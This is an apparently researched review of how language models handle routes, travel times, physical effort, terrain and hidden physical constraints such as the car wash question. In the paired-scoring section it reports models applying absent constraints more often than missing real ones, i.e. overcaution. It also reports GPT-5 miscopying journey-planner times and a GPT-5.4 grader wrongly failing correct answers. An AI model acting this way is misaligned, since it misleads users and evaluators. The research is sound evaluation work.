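A model that has the right coordinates for two places still needs information about which roads connect them. In *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2025) tested whether models can find a route when the prompt describes the road network in words. They removed part of each journey in GlobalTrace, their dataset of over 4,000 GPS recordings of real journeys, and asked models to reconstruct the missing part without a navigation tool.

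A model first chose a sequence of roads from a list of nearby roads and their connections, then generated coordinates along the chosen roads. The main score combines the share of the true path within 10 metres of the reconstruction with the share of the reconstruction within 10 metres of the true path.

| Method | Short gaps | Long gaps | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 69.9 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
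| GPT-4.1 with the road network | 68.4 | 58.1 | 63.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with the road network | 63.1 | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| Straight line | 65.7 | 25.0 | 45.4 |

The long gaps are more informative, because a straight line scored nearly as high as GPT-4.1 on the short ones. On the long gaps, GPT-4.1 scored more than twice as high as a straight line and almost as high as Google Maps.

That doesn't make GPT-4.1 nearly as good as Google Maps at finding the fastest route, because the test rewarded matching the path that someone actually took, and hikers and cyclists often take detours. GPT-4.1 also had clues to that path, including the length of the missing stretch and the traveller's speed and heading on either side of it. Even so, only 76% of its routes were fully connected. In the rest, at least one road didn't join the others.

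The format of the map made a large difference. On a separate set of journeys, GPT-4.1 scored 39.9 with no road network and only 42.3 with the raw map data. It scored 58.7 with a version that left out the detailed shapes of the roads, kept their connections and added each road's compass direction. This version also used less than half as much text as the raw data. Models did better at driving, cycling and bus journeys than at walking and hiking, and generally did worse in Africa, the Middle East and South America than in Europe and North America.

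All the models in this test are from 2025 or earlier, but in *UrbanGeoEval*, newer models such as Qwen3.5-397B also did worse at navigation than at calculating distances. One recurring error was inventing connections between points on the map, so a route could include a road that doesn't exist.

### What a map tool changes

Choudhary and colleagues gave the same models access to Limo, a set of 12 map tools they built. The tools look up places, measure routes and search for nearby places.

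| Model | Without tools | With Limo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 11.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0% | 73.6% |

Luna got every route question right. Its average time per question rose only from 6.2 to 6.4 seconds, and its cost roughly doubled but stayed well under a tenth of a cent. GPT-OSS 120B, an older model with freely available weights, did much worse than the others. It averaged more than one failed tool call for every two questions, which shows that models can't always use the tools they are given.

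One of the harder questions shows what the model still has to do. It asks for the cycling distance from the barbershop next to Fresh Thyme, a grocery shop, to the hotel inside "PMU". A model could answer it with five calls:

1. Geocode "Fresh Thyme". The tool returns the shop and a short identifier for it.
2. Search for the barbershop nearest to that identifier.
3. Geocode "Purdue Student Union". The model has to know that PMU stands for Purdue Memorial Union, and that the map lists the building under this other name.
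4. Search for a hotel inside the building.
5. Request a cycling route between the barbershop and the hotel. The tool returns the distance, the duration and the route.

The model passes identifiers from one call to the next, so it doesn't have to copy long coordinates. The search tools also don't match names by guesswork, so if the model hasn't found the shop yet, it gets an error instead of a plausible answer about the wrong place.

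On these 12 harder questions, Luna averaged 95.8% with low reasoning effort and 100% with high effort. The difference is only a few answers, but the mistakes were in the part of the task that the tools don't do. Two of them were picking the wrong Starbucks next to a Chipotle.

Choudhary and colleagues also tested Luna with tools that can query the same map as a database but can't calculate routes. Luna scored 75.8% overall and 0% on routes. In principle, a model could assemble a route from individual roads in the database, but Luna never got a correct answer this way. An agent that plans errands therefore needs a routing engine as well as access to a map.

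The near-perfect scores show that models used the tools correctly, but not that the distances match real-world distances. Limo and the answer key use the same routing engine and the same copy of the map, so if the map lacks a footpath, both give the same wrong distance. Limo also has no public transport routes, and its fixed copy of the map can't include current traffic.

### Estimates of travel time

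A search found no study that compares the travel times current models estimate without tools with those of a routing engine, for driving, walking or public transport. Such a test would be hard to repeat with live data because travel times change with traffic. *MobilityBench* (2026) avoids this by replaying recorded responses from a map service, so every model works from the same data. However, it tests agents that have map tools, so it doesn't measure what models know without them.

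There is some evidence about flights, but only from older models. *Iti-Validator* (Gadbail, Desai and Karlapalem, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 2 7B on writing timetables for trips covering four to six cities. It compared the time allowed for each flight with data from a flight information service. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini often allowed too little time. In one itinerary, GPT-4o-mini allowed 8 hours from Tokyo to Dubai, about 3 hours too few. Llama 2 usually allowed too much, in one case five days from Paris to Tokyo.

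In the four-city trips, 21% of Gemini's flights, 78% of GPT-4o-mini's and 92% of Llama 2's broke the timing rules. These figures are poor measures of how well the models estimate flight times, because the prompt specified the minimum flight time plus one hour, while the check described in the paper requires the flight time plus four hours. For a 10-hour flight, a model that followed the prompt exactly would allow 11 hours and fail a check that requires 14.

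Gadbail and colleagues also built a program that repairs the timetables. If a flight has too little time, the program moves the arrival to the departure time plus the minimum:

new arrival = departure + minimum travel time

If the allowance is more than twice the minimum, the program cuts it to twice the minimum. It then moves later departures where necessary to prevent overlaps and keep each stay at two days or more. Every repaired timetable passed, as expected, because the repairs and the checks use the same rules. The researchers also listed the errors and asked the models to fix them. Many timetables were still invalid after three attempts, because the models fixed some problems but left or introduced others.

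An experiment in *ChatPlanner* (Yang, Xue and Chen, 2026) comes closest to comparing a model with a routing service on local journeys. In September 2025, the researchers gave GPT-5 access to Google Maps and asked it to plan 45 public transport trips in London. If Google Maps returned nothing useful, GPT-5 could search two other journey planners on the web. The researchers then checked its answers by hand against Google Maps and the journey planner Citymapper.

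The researchers judged only 18 of the 52 routes GPT-5 suggested (35%) feasible. Nine routes had errors in departure times or total durations, and nine had missing walks or wrong walking times. The table shows the cases where the researchers recorded both the correct time and GPT-5's answer.

| Part of the trip | Correct time (minutes) | GPT-5's answer (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 9 | 4 |
| Walk | 6 | 1 |
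| Walk | 2 | 10 |
| Whole trip | 81–90 | 23 |
| Whole trip | 50 | 35–40 |
| Whole trip | 41 | 25 |

All three totals are too short, which is worse than too long for someone with a deadline. But the table lists only errors, so it can't show how far off GPT-5's times typically were. The feasibility judgements were also somewhat uneven, as the researchers counted the route with the 2-minute walk as infeasible, although allowing 10 minutes for it wouldn't stop anyone from completing the trip.

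GPT-5 took its times from journey planners, and Yang and colleagues attribute the wrong ones to GPT-5 miscopying or badly summarising what the planners returned. Other routes failed because GPT-5 sent a station name that the map service couldn't identify or left out part of the journey. Luna, a newer model, got a perfect score on routes in LimoBench, but on an easier task, where the tools returned a single distance and there were no timetables or changes of train.

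Yang and colleagues' own system, ChatPlanner, gives the language model less to do. A small model extracts the origin, destination and arrival time from the user's message, and the system matches the place names to a database of stops. An algorithm then searches the timetable for routes, and a language model presents the results from a short table. On the same 45 trips, 99% of its 73 routes were feasible, with no errors in travel or walking times. The algorithm assumes that services run to the timetable, so a delay could make a user miss a tight connection and arrive later than planned.

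## Can models judge physical effort, load and terrain?

An agent planning a journey has to estimate effort as well as time when the load is heavy, the path is steep or there is snow on the ground. Journey planners usually assume that the traveller can manage the walking, which is a poor assumption in these conditions. A good estimate would use the person's weight and fitness, the load, speed, slope and surface. Physiologists and mountaineers have formulas that cover most of these factors and give a rough standard for judging a model's answer.

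### Energy and effort

One MET is the rate at which a person sitting quietly uses oxygen, about 3.5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute. *Assessment of Physical Activity and Energy Expenditure* converts oxygen to energy at about 5 kilocalories per litre, so one MET is about 1.05 kilocalories per kilogram per hour (0.0035 × 60 × 5). Its MET scale runs from 0.9 for sleeping to 18 for running at 17.5 km/h.

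Researchers usually take MET values from the Compendium of Physical Activities, which first appeared in 1993 and covered 821 activities by its 2011 edition. *Attaching metabolic expenditures to standard occupational classification systems* reports that experts estimated some of these values from similar activities instead of measuring them. For the 2024 edition, Herrmann, Willis and colleagues removed data from people aged 60 and over, so its values may not suit a 70-year-old.

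Activities with the same name can take very different amounts of effort. The tracking guide from the Compendium of Physical Activities (2025) gives 4.0 METs for leisurely cycling and 16.0 for competitive mountain-bike racing. For resistance exercise, such as lifting weights, the Compendium lists 3.5, 5.0 and 6.0, while *Methods to Assess Energy Expenditure of Resistance Exercise* reports measurements from 3.0 to 8.0. Funke, Sagawa and colleagues note in *Put Your Muscle Into It* (2026) that a single value works fairly well for steady activities such as running, but poorly for yoga or dancing, where the intensity keeps changing.

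It's easy to put the wrong number into a simple energy calculation. De Bois, Amroun and Ammi (2020), in *Energy Expenditure Estimation Through Daily Activity Recognition Using a Smart-phone*, calculate that a 60-kilogram person uses 51 kilocalories by walking for 9 minutes and then riding a bus for 8. They use 4.5 METs for the walk, although their table gives 3.5. The example's walking speed is 4.5 km/h, so they may have entered the speed by mistake. The table's value gives 42 kilocalories.

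METs measure energy use, which is only part of what people mean by effort. A climb at 7 METs takes half the capacity of someone who can reach 14 METs, but nearly 90% of the capacity of someone who can reach only 8. Researchers measure how hard an activity feels by asking people to rate their perceived exertion, often on a scale from 6 to 20. Funke and colleagues point out that these ratings take practice and good self-assessment.

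### Estimating a hike

The Scottish mountaineer William Naismith published the best-known rule for walking times in 1892. He allowed an hour for every three miles on the map and another hour for every 2,000 feet of ascent. In its usual metric form, with distance in kilometres and ascent in metres, the rule is

hours = distance / 5 + ascent / 600

Naismith meant it for people in fair condition on easy expeditions. It leaves out rests and doesn't adjust for the steepness of the descent.

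In 1993, the geographer Waldo Tobler proposed a function that gives a walking speed for each slope:

speed = 6 × exp(−3.5 × |slope + 0.05|) km/h

The slope is the height gained divided by the horizontal distance, and is negative downhill. Walking speed in Tobler's function peaks at 6 km/h on a 5% descent and is about 5 km/h on level ground. Tobler suggested multiplying the speed by 0.6 for walking off a path. The function has no term for the walker's fitness or load.

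Consider a walk of 6 km up a mountain and 6 km back by the same path, with 900 metres of ascent.

| Step | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Naismith, whole walk | 12 ÷ 5 + 900 ÷ 600 | 3.9 hours |
| Tobler, going up | Slope 0.15, speed 2.98 km/h | 2.0 hours |
| Tobler, coming down | Slope −0.15, speed 4.23 km/h | 1.4 hours |
| Tobler, whole walk | 2.01 + 1.42 | 3.4 hours |

Using the wrong slope causes a larger error than the half-hour gap between the two rules. The walk ends where it began, so its average slope is zero, and a model that put zero into Tobler's function would get 2.4 hours. If the first 3 km are level and the next 3 km gain all 900 metres, Tobler's total rises to 4.1 hours, while Naismith's stays at 3.9. An agent therefore needs the height profile of the route as well as its length and total ascent.

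### Adding a pack, snow and other people

The US Army researchers Pandolf, Givoni and Goldman published an equation in 1977 for the energy cost of walking with a load. It gives the power M, in watts, that the walker's body uses:

M = 1.5W + 2.0(W + L)(L/W)² + η(W + L)(1.5V² + 0.35VG)

Here W is the person's weight and L is the load, both in kilograms. V is the speed in metres per second, G is the slope in percent, and η is a terrain factor that equals 1 on a hard, smooth surface. The first two terms give the energy needed to stand with the load, and the last gives the extra energy needed to move with it.

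A 70-kilogram person carrying a 15-kilogram pack up the mountain at Tobler's speed of 2.98 km/h, or 0.83 metres per second, would use about 570 watts, or 7 METs. The three terms contribute 105, 8 and 457 watts. Without the pack, the total would be about 480 watts. Around 100 of the 570 watts go into raising the person and the pack against gravity, and the body gives off most of the rest as heat. The ascent would use roughly 990 kilocalories, so a bad estimate also affects how much food to carry. Supplies were one of the problems when three novice hikers needed rescue after planning a climb with Gemini, according to OECD's *AI-Guided Hike Leads to Rescue on Mount Shasta* (2026).

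The equation can also be solved for speed, which shows how the ascent time depends on the walker and the conditions:

| Conditions | Time for the ascent |
|---|---|
| One walker at 7 METs on a firm path | 2.0 hours |
| A less fit walker, who can sustain 5 METs | 2.9 hours |
| The first walker in soft snow, 15 cm deep | 2.4–4.5 hours |
| Six equally fit walkers, each stopping for five minutes at a different time | 2.5 hours |

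The range for snow is wide because of a weakness in the equation. Soft snow of this depth has a terrain factor of about 2.5, and the equation multiplies all the energy used for movement by it, including the energy used for climbing. This gives 4.5 hours. But snow doesn't make the walker heavier, so the work of gaining height should stay about the same. Applying the factor only to the 1.5V² term gives 2.4 hours. Keeping the original speed would take over 15 METs by the published equation, more than most people can sustain.

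Groups are slower because they usually move at the pace of their least fit member and everyone waits when one person stops. If the less fit walker joined the group of six, the ascent would take about 3.4 hours instead of 2.5.

The equation also fails on steep descents. For the walk down, it gives about −235 watts, which would mean the walker's body gained energy. An agent can use it to plan the climb, but would need another method for the return.

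### Lifting

Ergonomists treat lifting separately, because a lift can injure someone while using very little energy. They often use the Revised NIOSH Lifting Equation, which comes from the US workplace safety institute. *Online Action Recognition for Human Risk Prediction with Anticipated Haptic Alert* (2024) gives its two parts:

recommended weight limit = 23 kg × HM × VM × DM × AM × FM × CM

lifting index = weight of the load / recommended weight limit

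The multipliers reduce the limit when conditions are worse than ideal. They cover the horizontal distance of the hands from the body, the height of the hands, the vertical distance of the lift, twisting, lifting frequency and grip quality. An index below 1 implies that the lift is safe for a healthy worker, and the risk of injury grows as the index rises.

The horizontal multiplier HM is 25 divided by the distance in centimetres between the hands and the ankles, with a maximum of 1. If a person holds a 20-kilogram parcel 25 cm away and everything else is ideal, the limit is 23 kilograms and the index is 20 ÷ 23 = 0.87. If the parcel is bulky and the hands are 50 cm away, the limit falls to 11.5 kilograms and the index rises to 1.74. An agent that knows only the parcel's weight can't tell these two cases apart.

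Investigators usually measure these distances by hand, which is slow. *Vision-Language Models for Ergonomic Assessment of Manual Lifting Tasks* (2026) explores whether vision-language models can estimate them from ordinary video instead. This would help assess a filmed lift, but an agent planning a lift from a typed request would still have to ask about the box.

### What researchers have measured

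A search found no benchmark that compares language models' estimates of human exertion with measurements. The search covered calorie and MET estimation, exercise prescription, lifting and ergonomics, perceived exertion and hiking time. The closest studies test other things, so there is no typical error factor to report for effort, even for older models.

*Large Language Models are Few-Shot Health Learners* (2023) built 100 test cases in which models estimate calories burned from an activity, a body weight and a duration. The correct answers come from the MET formula, with 8.5 METs for running, 7.5 for cycling and 3.5 for walking. A model could therefore score perfectly by reproducing the formula and still be wrong about how many calories a real person burns running up a hill.

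In *Health-LLM*, Kim, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked models to estimate the calories participants burned from their step counts and heart rates. The data came from 49 people who wore fitness devices in a laboratory. GPT-4's average error was 75 calories with no examples in the prompt and 24 with three. A random forest, a conventional statistical method, had an error of 25 after training on the same kind of data.

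The improvement is probably weak evidence of what GPT-4 knew about exertion. The prompt template gives steps and heart rate but not the activity's duration, which the number of calories directly depends on. Three examples would show the model roughly how large the answers should be, and results for small models also suggest that not knowing this was the main difficulty. *HealthSLM-Bench* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) ran the same kind of test on nine models with one to four billion parameters. The errors ranged from 20 calories for Llama-3.2-3B to 280 for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Llama-3.2-3B is unlikely to have understood exercise better than GPT-4, yet its error was much smaller than GPT-4's error without examples.

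When an agent plans an activity, it doesn't yet have heart rate data from that activity. Newer benchmarks don't fill this gap either. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) reviewed 53,587 tasks from eight benchmarks in November 2026. The tasks mostly involve analysing data that people have already recorded about themselves. The review excluded questions that don't use such data, so it would have missed a test based on written descriptions of activities.

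Exercise prescription comes closer to planning, but studies of it rely on expert opinion. In *Comparative performance of four large language models in generating evidence-based exercise prescriptions* (Feng and Wang, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3 wrote programmes for 30 invented patients, and three specialists rated the programmes. In *Evaluation of AI-generated exercise prescriptions for diverse cardiac conditions in rehabilitation*, experts reviewed programmes that a DeepSeek model wrote for five invented heart patients. They found no clearly unsafe recommendations and judged the starting intensities generally conservative.

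No patient followed these programmes for heart disease, so nobody knows how hard they would have felt. The model's task was also easier than predicting effort, because its programmes set targets for perceived exertion or heart rate, which a patient can meet by speeding up or slowing down. A hiker who has to be off a mountain before dark has much less freedom to change pace.

There is a little evidence about hiking difficulty, but it comes from models that don't generate text. *Do Sentence Transformers Learn Quasi-Geospatial Concepts from General Text?* (2024) tested how well sentence transformers match requests to descriptions of walking routes. These models turn passages into lists of numbers so that software can match passages with similar meanings. Requests that mentioned a "beginner hiker" or a "person with limited mobility" brought up shorter, flatter routes. The best matches for an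 "expert hiker" were longer but showed no convincing pattern in slope or total climb, so the models apparently linked expertise with distance more readily than with ascent. A request for someone who likes climbing uphill did bring up steeper routes.

Researchers could test this properly with existing technology by describing a person, a load and a route in words, asking a model for the energy cost, and comparing its answer with the cost calculated from the person's measured oxygen use. Sports watches would provide a useful comparison. *Accuracy of the Multisensory Wristwatch Polar Vantage's Estimation of Energy Expenditure* found that one watch's estimates were off by 20.6% on average. The watch did worst on household chores, where only 27% of its estimates were within 20% of the measured value. A model working from a description would have less information than the watch, so an average error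 of 20% would be a good result.

### Whether someone or something can cross the ground

Walking formulas assume that the ground can be crossed. Roboticists study whether it can, and call this traversability. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tele-Traversability* that it depends on what the robot can do and how much risk is acceptable, as well as on the terrain. For example, a large legged robot may be able to cross a ditch that stops a small wheeled one.

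GPSBench, the coordinate test by Truong and colleagues, includes a terrain task that starts from a pair of coordinates, so it doesn't test whether a particular walker or robot could cross the terrain.

*Towards Zero-Shot Terrain Traversability Estimation* (Germann, Mints and Neubert, 2025) tested this more directly, using photographs. "Zero-shot" means the models had no training on the task and saw no examples of it. The researchers collected 195 images containing 254 puddles, streams and other bodies of water. Seven people rated each body of water as 1 (smooth), 2 (rough), 3 (bumpy) or 4 (forbidden) for two robots, the wheeled Husky A200 and the four-legged Unitree B1. With two robots, there were 508 cases.

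The researchers tested GPT-4o and three small vision-language models that they had compressed to run on a robot. Each model received the image, the outline of the water, and a text describing the robot, the task and the scale. The researchers drew the outlines by hand, so the models didn't have to find the water.

No model had an F1 score above 0.51 on any of the four ratings. F1 combines the share of a model's uses of a rating that are correct with the share of the true cases it finds. A model that found half of the forbidden crossings, and was right half the time when it called a crossing forbidden, would score 0.5. GPT-4o was more consistent than the small models, whose answers changed with the wording of the prompt. Some prompts produced no usable rating. Germann and colleagues concluded that the models weren't ready for practical use. All four models are now old, and a search found no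 repeat of the test with current ones.

Even a much better model might not score well, because the human ratings are uncertain. Germann and colleagues report reasonable agreement among the seven raters, with a standard deviation below 1 in most cases, but on a four-point scale that still allows serious disagreement. If three raters chose 2, two chose 3 and two chose 4, the standard deviation would be only 0.83, although two raters would have forbidden a crossing that the other five allowed.

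The researchers call the problem "ill-posed", meaning that the available information doesn't determine a single answer. A photograph may not show how deep the water is or whether the bottom is firm. Published studies also define traversability in different ways. The scale also complicates the task because its first three ratings describe how rough the crossing is, while the fourth concerns whether to attempt it. The raters judged from the images alone and no robot drove through the water, so a model could disagree with the raters and be right.

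Robots in the field usually avoid much of this uncertainty by measuring the ground. A good example is the system that Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, built for a four-legged ANYmal D robot. It divides the ground into cells and uses a depth camera to estimate the height of each one. It then fits a plane to the cells around each point and calculates the slope:

slope angle = arctan √(a² + b²)

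Here a and b are the plane's gradients in two perpendicular horizontal directions. If the ground rises 15 cm per metre in one direction and is level in the other, the angle is 8.5°. The system blocks any cell whose slope exceeds the maximum set for the robot.

A plane fitted over a wide area can hide a kerb or a rock, so the system also looks for heights that differ from the plane. A stone 25 cm above the plane and half a metre away makes a local angle of 26.6° (arctan(0.25/0.5)), even on a gentle hill. The system marks the stone as impassable if this angle exceeds the robot's limit and enough neighbouring cells confirm the height. It then widens every obstacle to allow for the robot's size.

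These measurements make it possible to judge the ground against a known machine's limits, rather than by whether it looks bumpy. In 11 outdoor missions, the robot covered an average of 98.7% of the ground it could reach and worked without human intervention for 97.6% of the time. In some missions, an operator had to step in because fast camera movements made the system detect obstacles around the robot that weren't there. Operators also intervened when the robot was heading straight for an obstacle.

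Kafkasyali and colleagues note that a robot measuring only the shape of the ground has trouble distinguishing tall grass, which it can push through, from a solid obstacle of the same height. A language model could supply the knowledge that grass bends, but only if a camera or a person first identified the grass.

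## Can models tell when an action is physically impossible?

A robot can measure the ground before crossing it, but an agent working from a typed request may have to notice a constraint that the request doesn't state. In a question that spread across social media in February 2026, the user says the car wash is 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there to be washed, but all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

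### The car wash question

*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026), published four days after the post, reports a larger test. On a single run, 11 of the 53 models chose driving. Over ten more runs each, only five chose it every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. Another 33 never chose it, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results don't closely follow general ability, since the lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right in all ten runs and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro in only four.

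Some right answers were given for reasons unrelated to the car. Perplexity's Sonar first chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food causes pollution. In the ten repeat runs, it made the same argument but chose walking every time.

People also get the question wrong. The data company Rapidata put it to 10,000 people for Wunderlich, and 71.5% correctly chose driving, close to GPT-5's seven out of ten. Some participants may have answered at random without reading the question, but about 57% would have had to do so to produce this result if everyone else had answered correctly. Some people therefore probably made the same mistake as the models.

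The question is now too well known to be a good test of new models. Opper, the company that ran the 53-model test, has since asked it again on its public question pages. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast chose the car, while on another page Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B recommended walking. One answer cited the published test and named models that pass it. Any model trained after February 2026 may have learned the answer from that test, so a correct reply from Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would be weak evidence of how it handles other hidden constraints. The studies below mostly use less familiar questions, but the newest models they cover are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which both have successors.

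### How distance competes with the constraint

The most detailed study comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*. They began with seven models whose weights are public, which let them calculate the probability of each answer directly. Their score at distance d is

s(d) = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

A positive score means that the model prefers walking. The researchers calculated it at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, which has no hidden constraint. If the constraint settled the matter, the car wash score would stay below zero at every distance and barely change. Instead, it fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee shop score:

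s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ

The constraint adds a roughly constant shift, δ, whose average ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 across models. The shift alone doesn't determine the answer, as two models from the same family show.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a coffee shop 10 m away | +4.6 | +0.9 |
| Score for a car wash 10 m away | +2.7 | −2.1 |
| Average shift over all distances | −2.0 | −2.5 |
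| Shortest tested distance at which it prefers to drive to the car wash | 3 km | 10 m |

At 10 metres, GPT-OSS-20B gives walking to the car wash about 15 times the probability of driving (e^2.7), while GPT-OSS-120B gives driving about eight times the probability of walking. Yet the constraint that the car must be there shifts their scores by similar amounts. The larger model is right mainly because it favours walking only weakly, even to a coffee shop. If it had started from the smaller model's score of +4.6, its shift of 3.0 at this distance would still have left it favouring walking.

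The other five models also preferred walking at the distance in the question. Li and colleagues repeated the test with a petrol station and a tyre shop, and the correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80 in all 21 combinations of model and scenario.

An agent doesn't need a flat curve, because a sloping curve still gives the right answer as long as it stays below zero. Four of six models were right at every distance when asked how to get a heavy purchase home, even though their curves sloped. The method also measures a model's immediate answer, without letting it reason in writing first. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving on all six phrasings of the car wash question with this method, but chose it only once in ten runs of Wunderlich's test, which required a written reason. The curves therefore don't reliably show what advice a user would receive.

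### Which constraints models miss

Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts and ran them on 14 models to find out how common these failures are. In 142 of the prompts, an attractive option such as the nearest or cheapest one conflicts with a hidden constraint.

| Kind of constraint | Example | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: something has to be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
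| Procedure: a required step or time window | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope: the place doesn't offer the service | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| Capability: the means can't do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity: a precondition doesn't hold | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

Presence was the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models, but scores on it varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1%, GPT-5.4 60.6% and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. Presence may be harder because a sofa or a flat tyre is an obvious obstacle as soon as the prompt mentions it, while the car wash question requires the model to keep track of where the car is.

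Accuracy also depends on how appealing the prompt makes the tempting option sound. In 19 scenarios that each came in three versions, average accuracy was 70.0% when the prompt made that option sound very close, quick or cheap, 76.1% with a moderate version and 84.3% with a weak one. A user could therefore get different advice by writing "50 metres from my front door" instead of "a ten-minute walk".

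### Scoring questions in pairs

A model may recommend driving to the car wash because the car has to be there, or because it recommends driving in most cases. The trick question alone can't show which reason applies, so a second question is needed in which the user is going only to buy a gift card. The car then doesn't have to be there, and walking is the better answer.

Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions, with a small edit separating the two versions in each pair. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object that is too heavy to carry with one that is light enough. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the best action in each version, and the edit had to reverse which action was best. Ten models then answered each question seven times, choosing between two labelled options.

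Let pA be the probability that a model chooses the action the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and pR the probability that it chooses the same action once the edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity S and balanced accuracy are then

S = pA − pR

balanced accuracy = (pA + 1 − pR) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

GPT-5.4 had a pA of 0.92 and a pR of 0.31. Its selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and its balanced accuracy was (1 + 0.61) / 2, or about 0.81. A model that always chose the cautious action would get every trick question right, but its selectivity would be 0 and its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as chance.

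| | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

All ten models applied constraints that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. Accuracy on the trick questions alone therefore overstated each model's accuracy across both versions of the questions by half the difference between the two error rates. For GPT-5.4, that is (0.31 − 0.08) / 2, or about 11 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the trick questions but fourth on both versions combined.

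DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly above the human raters, although the 95% confidence interval for its selectivity, 0.82 to 0.92, includes their score. A new group of people would probably score lower than these raters, because the researchers chose the pairs using the same ratings that produced the human score and dropped scenarios on which people disagreed.

Models again did worst on presence constraints, choosing the right action in 73% of answers, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for the other kinds. When the user wanted new tyres fitted at a shop across the street, models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models haven't solved the car wash problem. That conclusion fits GPT-5.4, which scored 47% on presence constraints, much better than it fits Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both scored 100%. However, there were only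 16 pairs of this kind, and the models may have seen the original question by the time of the test in July 2026, although Opus 4.6 had passed Wunderlich's test within days of the original post.

Balanced accuracy also gives equal weight to ruling out a feasible action and accepting an infeasible one, which may not suit an agent's task. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while walking to a car wash without the car wastes the trip. In other cases, being too cautious is the more expensive error, as when an agent hires a van to move a lamp.

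An AI grader can make models look more cautious than they are. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. When the grading instructions described the hidden constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in cases where the edit had removed that constraint. When given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 correctly. The scores in the table above avoid this problem because a simple program read each model's choice of A or B.

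### Do better prompts help?

Early results suggested that the right prompt could fix the problem. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a version of the car wash question with the distance set at 100 metres, running each of several prompts 20 times. With no extra instructions, the model never recommended driving. Adding facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised the rate of driving recommendations to 30%. A template that asked for the situation, task, action and result, in that order, raised it to 85%, and using both raised it to 95%.

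The "task" line seems to have made the difference. With the template alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. The model already had the information it needed, and writing the goal down put the car into the text it used to produce the rest of the answer.

The benefit disappeared in a more realistic setting. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, placed the same template inside an interview-coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 100 of 100 trials with the template alone, but in 0% or 30% of trials with the longer prompt, depending on the user profile. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. One response supports this explanation, because it recommended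 a walk before correctly explaining that the car had to be there. However, the two prompts differ in many other ways, and the experiment didn't change the order of answer and reasoning on its own.

Neither of Jo's studies included a version in which walking was correct, so a prompt that made the model favour driving would also have scored well. Li and colleagues tested three prompts with four models on both halves of their pairs. The prompts asked the model to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and model, only breaking the goal into steps with DeepSeek R1 produced a statistically reliable improvement, raising selectivity by 0.04.

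When prompted to list conditions, GPT-5.4 answered the trick questions about as accurately as before, but it applied absent constraints 5 percentage points more often. A fourth prompt, which asked models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable, did far more harm. It lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, while the model's accuracy on the trick questions barely changed. A test with only trick questions would have missed almost all of this harm.

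On the 500 earlier prompts, the same condition-listing prompt had raised the share that GPT-5.4 got right on all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. Paired scoring may not fully explain why that gain vanished. On the earlier set, GPT-5.4 improved both when the constraint applied and when it didn't, so it hadn't just become more cautious. The two tests also differ in format and grading, and GPT-5.4 had little room to improve on the trick questions in the pairs. Llama 4 Scout's overall score on the earlier set was more clearly misleading, because it rose by 6.6 points even though the model's score on prompts with an active constraint fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

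### Noticing the problem and carrying on

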